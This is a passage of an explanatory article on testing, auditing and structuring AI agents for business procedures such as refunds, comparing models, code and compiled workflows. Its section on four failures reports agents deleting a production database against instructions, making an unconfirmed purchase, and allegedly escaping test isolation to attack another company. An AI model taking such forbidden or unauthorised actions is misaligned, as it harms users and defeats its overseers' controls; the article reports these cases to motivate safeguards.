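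Surveys of builders can't fill this gap, because they mostly collect opinions. In the survey for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software-engineering agents, respondents rated statements on five-point scales. The researchers dropped nine of the 89 submissions for giving too little evidence that the respondent had built such an agent. Of the remaining 80, 55 came through Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies.

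In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. Such failures are evidently common, but the 61% isn't a failure rate, because a company with one failure in the year counts the same as a company with one every day.

### Four failures

Air Canada offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the family, but not if they apply after the trip. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about these fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36 and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the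 refund. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that they could have found the correct rule with one click. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

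Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the case as an AI system inventing a policy, but the reply could have come from an outdated script. The airline was liable either way. It lacked a check that compared the chatbot's answers with the policy page. A check on refunds would not have helped, because staff applied the policy correctly when they refused the payment, and the airline still had to pay because of the chatbot's promise.

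The second failure occurred in 2025, when the AI assistant of Replit, whose software writes and runs code for users, deleted a production database, which holds live data. Rabanser and colleagues cite press reports that the assistant's instructions forbade this. The deletion went through, so neither the assistant's permissions nor a gate enforced the prohibition, which existed only as text in its instructions. If the assistant had been able to write only to a copy of the database, it could have ignored the same instruction without destroying live data.

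Rabanser and colleagues also list an incident closer to step 5 of the refund procedure, in which Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They point out that the agents in these incidents had seemed capable in internal assessments.

The 2026 case comes from a laboratory test rather than a business procedure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November after 700 AI agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the allegation is right, the test agents were not properly isolated, since they could reach another company's systems. The shop would make an equivalent mistake if it connected a test agent to its real payment system.

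Future claims may be much larger than Moffatt's. Insurers expect multimillion-dollar claims over "rogue" agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI CEOs Could Be Held Liable For Rogue Model Actions* (2026).

### From past cases to live customers

The easiest trial uses refund cases that staff have already closed. The shop hides the outcome, restores the records to how they were at the time, and has the agent propose the next action at each point in the conversation. Without the restored records, the headphones would appear as already refunded and the agent would rightly refuse to refund them again. Where the agent and the staff member disagree, someone has to check the written procedure to decide which action was correct, because staff make mistakes too.

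The next step is shadow running, in which the agent reads live cases alongside the staff and proposes actions, but the software doesn't execute any of its write actions. This exposes the agent to current products, complaints and time-outs that are missing from old cases.

In both trials, the customer is talking to a staff member instead of the agent. Suppose the agent would have asked, "Shall I refund $240 to your card?", but the staff member asked for a photo of the headphones. The customer's next message then responds to a request the agent never made. Past cases and shadow running can therefore test single decisions, but not whether the agent can complete a whole conversation properly.

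The shop needs a limited release. It could give the agent 100 randomly chosen requests below $50, which caps the refunds at risk at $5,000. If staff pick the easy cases instead, the results won't hold for the rest. A release this small reliably reveals only common faults. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100. Requests below $50 also never reach the supervisor's step, so the next stage should include some above $200, with a person confirming each payment.

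Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 placed similar limits on their deployed agents. One team's agent recommended repairs to live systems, and engineers carried them out. Another team's agent wrote bug reports but couldn't change the production system.

### Auditing a sample of traces

Once the agent handles cases alone, code can check every trace for the steps that leave a record. Checking consent and disclosures requires reading the conversations, and no team can read 10,000 of them a month. Two of the interviewed teams divide the work between an LLM judge and experts. The judge scores its confidence in each output, and the experts review the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

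The random sample matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the judge flags 200 of 10,000 refund cases, and staff confirm that 60 of them broke the procedure. Staff also read 400 of the 9,800 unflagged cases and find two violations. The estimate for the month is

60 + (2/400) × 9,800 = 109

or about 1.1% of cases. A shop that read only the flagged cases would report 0.6%. The estimate is still rough, because two violations in 400 are compatible at 95% confidence with anything from about 6 to 175 among the unflagged cases. If the shop wants a narrower range, it has to read more of the cases that look fine, which is tedious work and easy to cut.

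The shop also needs a rule for when to act on the audit's results. Suppose it tolerates one missing consent in 1,000 cases and audits 500 random cases a week. At that rate, three or more violations would turn up in only about 1.4% of weeks, so three is a reasonable point at which to pause the agent and investigate. Over a year, this rule has roughly an even chance of causing at least one false alarm, which does little harm if staff can take over for a day. The shop should act on the very first refund to a stranger's card.

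### Handing a case to a person

The refund state machine already sends a case to staff when the identity check or the approval stalls. Every state should also send the case to staff when the customer asks for a person or a gate has blocked the same action twice.

Checks on a model's output mostly help by picking out cases to hand over to a person. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a benchmark of six such checks, in which voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not recover any accuracy. It recommends tracking yield, the share of records that get through, as well as accuracy. For example, if a check holds back 80 of 1,000 refund cases and the agent handles 915 of the other 920 correctly, accuracy is 99.5% and yield is 92%, and the shop needs staff to handle the remaining 8%.

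California will soon make the handover a legal duty for large companies. The law (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026) covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue and takes effect on 1 January 2027. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the company must make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to book an appointment within one business day. It must not present the chatbot as a human. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, though only public prosecutors can sue.

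Escalation can also overload the staff. With 10,000 cases a month and a yield of 92%, about 27 cases a day go to people. If the order lookup fails and every case escalates, the staff get more than 330 a day. The shop should decide in advance which of those cases can wait for an appointment.

### Rolling back

The shop can go back to an earlier version only if it has kept that version's model, prompt, tool descriptions, schema and gate rules. These parts all affect each other, and nobody has tested an old prompt with a new gate. Each trace should record which version produced it. Otherwise the shop can't tell which refunds to review after it finds a fault.

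The team also needs a rule for cases that are still open when it rolls back a faulty agent. The safest rule is to keep facts from the shop's own systems, such as the supervisor's approval, and to recheck anything that only the faulty agent had judged, such as consent. Staff must still review the refunds the agent paid, because rolling it back doesn't recover that money.

### Why every change needs the full test set

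Upgrading to a newer model can break a working system. Pan and colleagues report that prompts, surrounding software and tests become fitted to the behavior of one model. They also report that one team had to keep old models running alongside new ones because upgrades broke its workflows. They give no failure rates from before and after the upgrades, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some changes between models are unrelated to ability, such as the fixed temperature of Anthropic's newer models.

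Banks face this problem with suspicious-activity reports, which they file with the authorities when they suspect money laundering. An investigator writes each report from transaction data, account details, messages, outside alerts and the customer's identity file, according to *Co-Investigator AI* (2025). Models are still poor at this kind of investigation. Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, reports that the best of 14 models tested on anti-money-laundering investigations had a pass rate of 43%.

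InfoQ's *Engineering Around Non-Determinism* describes a way to have models draft these reports anyway. A knowledge graph, which stores facts and the links between them, ties the drafts to evidence. The developers keep a golden dataset, a collection of cases with approved answers, and rerun it as a regression test to check that what used to work still does. Two layers of judges grade the drafts. Release gates in the development pipeline block any version that fails, and people review the drafts in use. The article's goal is "zero-hallucination compliance". No release test can prove that a system has reached it, since even 300 drafts without an error are consistent with a failure rate of about 1%, so human review is still necessary.

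The refund shop can run the same kind of test, but it should compare versions case by case. Here are invented results for 1,000 test cases:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 985 | 5 |
| Old version fails | 7 | 3 |

The total rises from 990 to 992, but if all five new failures are missing approvals, the new version is worse at the step that matters most. A shop that looked only at totals would release it anyway. Some cases will flip between passing and failing by chance, so the shop should also run the old version twice and count how many flip. If neither version is better, a flip is equally likely in either direction, so a split of seven to five is unremarkable, while a split of 11 to 1 would occur about 0.6% of the time.

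Teams skip tests that take too long. Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* describes how Airbnb sped up its evaluation, and attributes most of the delay to infrastructure rather than model quality. It also notes that the same judge can grade the same output differently. If the shop changes its judge, it should first have the new one grade some old traces. Otherwise, lower scores from a stricter judge may look like a decline in the agent.

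A policy change needs the same full test. When the shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14, it must change the prompt, the gate's rule, the expected results for days 15 to 30 and the page that customers read. If it forgets the page, its website will give two different rules, as Air Canada's did. The procedure must also specify which window applies to a customer who bought the headphones the day before the change, and the test set needs a case for it.

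## Choosing between a model, ordinary code and a mixture

When the shop cuts its refund window to 14 days, it has to change the number in both the prompt and the gate, because the model and the code each apply the rule. It could have only one of them apply it. Some people in the software industry expect models to take over such rules and replace the code. Others want code to apply the rules, with a model either interpreting what customers say or writing the code once and having no further role in the process.

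### Plain language as the program

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made a bold case for models in a podcast interview. He predicted that business applications could "collapse" in the era of agents, as Fisher (2024) reports in *Microsoft CEO*. He described these applications as databases with rules on top and said, "The business logic is all going to these agents", according to Windows Central. If that happened, the shop would keep its order database and its written procedure, and a model would apply the procedure to the database.

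In the June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later ran AI at Tesla, describes how neural networks replaced hand-written code in Tesla's driver-assistance software (Karpathy, 2025). The software once contained a lot of hand-written code and a few networks that recognised images. As the networks improved, they took over jobs such as combining the views from several cameras, and the engineers deleted the code that had done them. Karpathy calls prompts programs written in English and sees them "eating through the stack" in the same way. Karpathy (2026) gives a newer example, an app called menugen that takes one image and returns another. A model can now do the whole job "with no classical code needed".

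Both examples involve interpreting images, for which nobody has written adequate rules. But the refund window needs only one line of code that compares two dates. O'Reilly quotes Karpathy's own rule of thumb that ordinary software "easily automates what you can specify", while trained models automate what you can verify. The talk also advises developers to become fluent in hand-written code, trained networks and prompts, and to build partly autonomous products in which people check the model's work. In *Karpathy*, Trencseni (2025) replied that most business logic still runs as ordinary code.

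When a procedure is written in plain language, a manager can change it without waiting for a programmer, and a model can often handle situations it doesn't mention. Karpathy's post recommends replacing installation scripts with written instructions. A script has to cover every kind of computer in advance, while a model can inspect the one it is working on and adapt. That flexibility helps when a customer rambles, but not in step 6, which exists to ensure that the money goes only to the original card.

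### The model reads and the code decides

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues for what it calls structured automation. For example, when a customer writes, "Hey, you messed up my order!", the model asks what is missing. A tested workflow, not the model, then checks whether the items shipped separately, are still in transit or were out of stock, and decides whether to offer a refund or a new shipment.

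The best evidence for this division comes from an experiment on whether models fail because they misread a case or because they draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 17 fast systems that pick an action from a list without writing out any reasoning, and one model that does reason, GPT-6.1. They generated 1,200 cases in which the model was given a numbered list of four rules and had to apply the first one whose condition held. Separately, they asked each model whether each condition held.

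| Model | Model decides from the trace | Model decides with its own answers added | Code decides from those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Clef-27B | 59.3% | 74.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.4% | 76.7% | 96.5% |

These models got almost all the facts right but still chose the wrong action in a fifth to nearly half of the cases. In 125 of its 251 errors, JEV skipped a rule that applied and used a later one. In another 103, it acted on a true fact that had nothing to do with the rules. A refund agent would make this second mistake if it correctly identified an order as 45 days old but paid because the item was faulty, when the refund rules don't consider faults.

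The result is weaker for models that reason first. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 92.8% of cases, and 60 of its 86 errors involved a misread fact. Adding its own answers to the input made almost no difference because they contained the same misreadings, and code would have applied the rules correctly but to the wrong facts. One fast model, Gemma-4-31B, reached 99.1% without help.

Code can also replace the model only when the facts determine the action. The purchase date and the request date determine whether a refund request falls within the window, but no short list of facts determines what to do for a customer who wants "something done" about a broken gift. When Li and colleagues gave the models correct answers to questions about 2,783 cases from less artificial tasks, accuracy rose by only 3 to 7 points for most of the fast systems. The questions had not covered everything the decision depended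 on, such as which goal to pursue next.

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) generalizes this into the principle that each duty should go to the component that can carry it out, and that code should enforce whatever it can check. It also points out that nothing inside a database can show that an agent understood a request, so a refund for the wrong item can still pass the code's checks.

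### Writing the code once

The O'Reilly article also describes a more thorough separation, with the slogan "Generate once, run reliably forever". A model writes a program from the procedure, people test the program, and it then handles every case. Engineers call the result a compiled workflow, after the compilers that turn source code into something a computer can run.

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, describe such a system. Several of them, including both lead authors, work at XY.AI Labs, a company that builds this kind of software. Their system works as follows:

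1. A person describes the workflow in a structured text file.
2. Software picks tested templates for the routine parts, such as database access and retries.
3. A model writes only the business logic, in functions of 20 to 50 lines.
4. The code goes through a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run and a comparison with known correct outputs. If it fails, the model tries again with the error message.

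On 400 function-calling tasks, in which a system has to turn a request into the right call with the right arguments, 384 of the compiled workflows (96%) gave correct outputs. They used no model at run time and took a median of 4.5 milliseconds, compared with about two seconds for a model call. All 16 failures passed the syntax check and the trial run, and only the comparison with known outputs exposed them.

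The 96% is the share of workflows that the system compiled correctly. The study doesn't report how well the finished code handles new requests. Code that works for "refund order 1182" may fail on "I want my money back for the headphones".

The second test shows what happens when inputs vary. The researchers ran 5,680 invoices with different layouts and poor scans through five systems, including these three:

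| System | Key fields correct | Line items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Code with fixed text patterns | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| Code that calls a model to read each field | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| One model call per invoice | 80.0% | 74.5% |

Pure code found only 9.2% of currency amounts and 10.1% of customer names. Code that could call a model to read the invoices matched the model alone on key fields. It took a median of 2.7 seconds per invoice, though retries raised the average to 10.3 seconds. Trooskens and colleagues conclude that most business processes need this mixture, and that full compilation should be reserved for processes in which every step has structured inputs. At an 80% success rate, someone still has to check the invoices, whichever system reads them.

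### When compilation pays for itself

Suppose writing the code takes G tokens, a model that handles each case directly uses r tokens per case, and the compiled code still uses c tokens per case for reading. After n cases, the model has used nr tokens and the compiled workflow G + nc. The two are equal when

n* = G / (r − c)

In the function-calling test, generating the code took 9,600 tokens (G), the model used 552 tokens per case (r), and the code used none (c). The break-even point (n*) is therefore 17.4 cases, so the code uses fewer tokens in total from the 18th case. After 1,000 cases, the model has used 57 times as many tokens as the code. If the code still needed 300 tokens per case for reading, the break-even point would be about 38 cases.

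These figures leave out people. Someone has to describe the workflow, prepare the test cases, review the code and repair it when something changes. In money, the number of months until the code pays for itself is

F / (v × s − u)

where F is the one-off cost, v the number of cases per month, s the saving per case and u the monthly cost of upkeep. Take invented figures for the refund desk: $2,000 to write and test the code, 10,000 cases a month, 5 cents saved per case and $300 a month for upkeep. The code pays for itself in ten months. Below 6,000 cases a month it never does, because upkeep costs more than the model calls it replaces.

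Preventing errors can save more money than using fewer tokens. If the code prevents one $50 mistake in every 1,000 cases, it saves another 5 cents per case. That cuts the payback time to under three months and the minimum volume to 3,000 cases.

### Turning repeated steps into tools

Amazon runs a partly compiled system in one of its warehouses. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alarms on a loading dock, such as one for a robot standing idle because of a blocked conveyor. The written procedure is a decision tree with 44 checks that each require data from the warehouse's systems. Previously, the agent wrote new code for each check every time an alarm went off, which often took 10 to 20 model calls.

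Now a model writes a tool for each check in advance. It is first given three real examples of an agent carrying out the check, including the code, the data returned and whether the verdict was right. It then writes a function, runs it on 100 to 200 labelled cases and has up to three rounds to fix any failures. With the worked examples and repairs, GLM-4.7, the model that Amazon uses, produced a fully correct tool 94.5% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the best version of the process that used only the text of the procedure. Of the 44 tools in the library that Amazon deployed, 42 passed every test case the researchers had held back.

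The tools cut the median time per alarm by 42% in production. Letting the main agent call them directly, instead of through a second agent, cut the time by another 62% in a controlled test. On 1,500 past alarms, the error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. Without the tools, agents sometimes used a similar but wrong measurement, or reached the right conclusion and reported it incorrectly.

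Building the library took 800,000 tokens. With it, the agent generates about 8,800 fewer tokens per alarm, which makes up for those tokens after about 91 alarms. The tools have since handled more than 5,000. The system still uses a model to move through the decision tree, and if a tool crashes, the agent writes code for that check as it did before. Amazon has tried the method on only one application, so the results may not apply to a refund desk.

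### Turning written skills into programs

*SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) compiles an entire procedure into a program. It works on skills, the files of written instructions that many agents now use for particular kinds of task. A strong model lists every requirement in a skill, with the sentence it came from and whether it is mandatory, optional or prohibited, and a critic model looks for omissions. The strong model then arranges the requirements into a graph of typed operations, which ordinary software turns into the program. Unlike pseudo-code that a model still follows, the program controls the order of the steps.

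One example is a skill for handling medical data, where nobody may send protected health information to an outside company without a particular contract. In the compiled program, a model judges whether a text contains such information, and the code then looks up the contract and blocks the transmission if there is none.

The researchers tested 11 skills for compliance work with four models. When the models read the skills as text, they met between 26.2% and 54.0% of the requirements on average. When they used programs that Claude Opus 5 had compiled from the skills, all four met 100%, and with programs from two other compilers they met at least 96.4%. Rewording instructions helped much less. One system revised GPT-4o's instructions over 45 trials and raised the model's adherence from 32.6% to 37.2%.

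There is some reason to doubt the perfect score, because GPT-5 judged adherence and could use the program's structure as evidence as well as what happened in the run. About 16% of the mandatory requirements existed only as instructions to the model inside a step, yet according to the judge, even the small Llama-3.1-8B met all of them. Experts had reviewed the lists of requirements, but the study reports no human check of the verdicts. Still, a lenient judge can't easily explain a gain this large. On a separate benchmark with its own automatic checks, the share of checks passed also rose, by 3.5 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 20.8 for Claude Opus 5.

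Three of the four models used 21% to 45% fewer tokens with the compiled skills, not counting the tokens used for compilation. Llama-3.1-8B used 2.13 times as many, because without the compiled skills it had stopped before finishing the procedure. The study gives no figures for speed or monetary cost.

### What compilation leaves unsolved

An agent that misreads one step of a procedure in 1% of cases makes scattered mistakes. If a program counts a 30-day refund period from delivery instead of purchase, it wrongly pays every customer who asks between the two deadlines. The program's error is easier to find because a single test case between those deadlines exposes it, but somebody has to think of that case.

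At Amazon, four of the 44 checks caused almost all the remaining failures. Three involved situations, such as missing values, that neither the procedure nor the labelled cases covered, and the fourth had an ambiguous averaging period. In a trial with Claude Opus 4.6, adding examples and clarifying the text raised the share of correct tools from 94.5% to 99.9%. The compiler could not have clarified the text, because only the procedure's owner knew the intended meaning.

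Requirements can also get lost when a procedure is turned into code. In the study by Dantanarayana and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol lost 2.5% of the mandatory requirements. *Compiled AI* seems to contain another example. Its sample workflow approves a weight-loss drug partly on the patient's body mass index (BMI), and the specification requires a check that the BMI is between 10 and 100. The printed code checks a blood-sugar value but not the BMI. Unless the extraction step does the BMI check, a patient could be approved because the model misread a BMI of 26.5 as 265.

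Unforeseen inputs are also a problem, as the invoices showed. The O'Reilly article suggests letting a model handle rare, low-risk requests, logging them, and writing a workflow for any type that becomes common. A shop could do this with questions about gift wrapping. A request for a refund by an unexpected method should go to staff, because it is rare but not low-risk.

Finally, the data that code receives can change. One of Amazon's data sources switched without notice from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. A tool that compares this value with a limit of 50 would keep running but treat every value as below the limit. A monitoring agent noticed the shift in the logged values. In another case, a field had a different type in production than in testing. Agents that wrote fresh code had silently adapted to the difference, whereas the tool raised an error that led the engineers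 to the cause. Fixed code therefore needs more repairs than an agent that writes fresh code, but it makes faults in the surrounding systems easier to see.

### When code is cheap to write

AI has made code much cheaper to produce. Dubach (2026) reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy found coding agents only "kind of helpful" until a turning point in December 2025. If an agent cuts the cost of writing and testing the refund code from $2,000 to $200, the payback time in the earlier example falls from ten months to one.

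However, the minimum volume stays at 6,000 cases a month because it depends on the cost of maintaining the code, not the cost of writing it. AI-written code may be harder to maintain. The functions in *Compiled AI* scored 23.8 on a standard complexity measure that counts the separate paths through a function, while code written by people scored 8. But Kujanpää and colleagues repair a faulty tool by rerunning their pipeline and reviewing the result. They expect this to be the main advantage over hand-written tools. If maintaining the code becomes as cheap as writing it, compilation will make sense for much smaller businesses.

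The low cost of writing code also complicates Nadella's prediction. Latent Space (2026), introducing a later interview with Nadella, notes that people are re-evaluating the "End of SaaS", the idea that subscription software is finished, because the choice between building and buying has changed so much. A shop might well stop paying for a standard refund application, but it could then put its refund rules in a small program of its own instead of an agent's prompt.

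### When a model can replace code

Six conditions help to decide whether a model should do a step that code could do.

| Condition | Points to a model | Points to code or staff |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Nobody can state them exactly | A formula or list covers them |
| Inputs | Free text, speech, scans | Dates, amounts, menu choices |
| Errors | Cheap and reversible | Expensive or permanent |
| Checking | Someone can spot a mistake at a glance | Checking takes as long as doing the step |
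| Volume | Dozens of cases a month | Thousands |
| Change | The rules themselves change often | Only the numbers in them change |

The choice depends first on whether a step's rules or inputs need interpretation. Comparing a date with a limit doesn't, so ordinary code is enough, and there is no reason to use a model even if its mistakes would be harmless. If a step does need interpretation, whether a model can be used alone depends on how much harm errors would do and how easily its output can be checked.

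Frequent change is a weaker reason to use a model than people tend to think. It is easy to edit "30 days" in either a prompt or a setting that code reads. Amazon's tools take their limits from a settings store, so one library can serve several sites. A model has an advantage when the structure of the rule changes rather than just a value in it, for example if the shop runs a new promotion every week with its own conditions on returns.

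A market trader with 20 refunds a month, all below $50, could reasonably put the whole procedure in a model's prompt and approve each payment by hand. Even if every refund were wrong, the trader would lose less than $1,000 a month. The same design would fail at 10,000 cases a month because nobody could review them all.

The comparison should also include the staff who do the step now. Published error rates for staff are scarce. Kujanpää and colleagues call manual diagnosis of alarms "error-prone" but give no figure. The shop can measure its own rate by running its process check on a few hundred refunds that staff handled. If staff skip the approval on one large refund in 200 and the agent skips it on one in 500, the agent is an improvement even if it misses the shop's target. Code that reads the approval record would still be better than both.

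### The seven refund steps

Applied to the shop's procedure, the conditions give this division of work:

| Step | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Code | An exact match settles it, and a mistake could expose private data |
| 2. Order | Model proposes, customer confirms | People describe items in their own words and can see a wrong choice at once |
| 3. Window | Code | It needs only two dates and a limit |
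| 4. Approval | Code compares the amount, supervisor decides | The comparison is exact but the decision needs judgement |
| 5. Consent | Code, through a button; a model on the phone | A button leaves nothing to interpret |
| 6. Refund | Code | The order record names the card, and the payment is hard to recover |
| 7. Reason | Model picks from a list | The complaint is free text, and a wrong entry costs $2 |

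The model also handles the conversation, but its output can't trigger a payment. A customer who logs in, selects an order, presses the button and picks a reason doesn't need a model. The shop should offer that route first and keep the model for people who write or phone.

The phone is the weak point, because the model has to interpret whether the caller consented. If one customer in ten phones and the model wrongly records consent for 1% of those callers, the shop gets one missing consent per 1,000 customers, which is the most it tolerates. Ruling out a 1% error rate on calls would take about 300 different test calls without a mistake. If the model can't pass that test, the shop can send callers a text message with the button.

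The shop doesn't need a compiler like SIGIL for a seven-step procedure. A developer or a coding agent can write the program, someone who knows the procedure can read all of it, and the test cases at day 30, day 31, $200.00 and $200.01 already exist. The model still has to tell customers the return window, so the shop should store it once, with the date it takes effect. The code, the prompt and the web page can all take the number from there, so the change from 30 days to 14 takes one edit.
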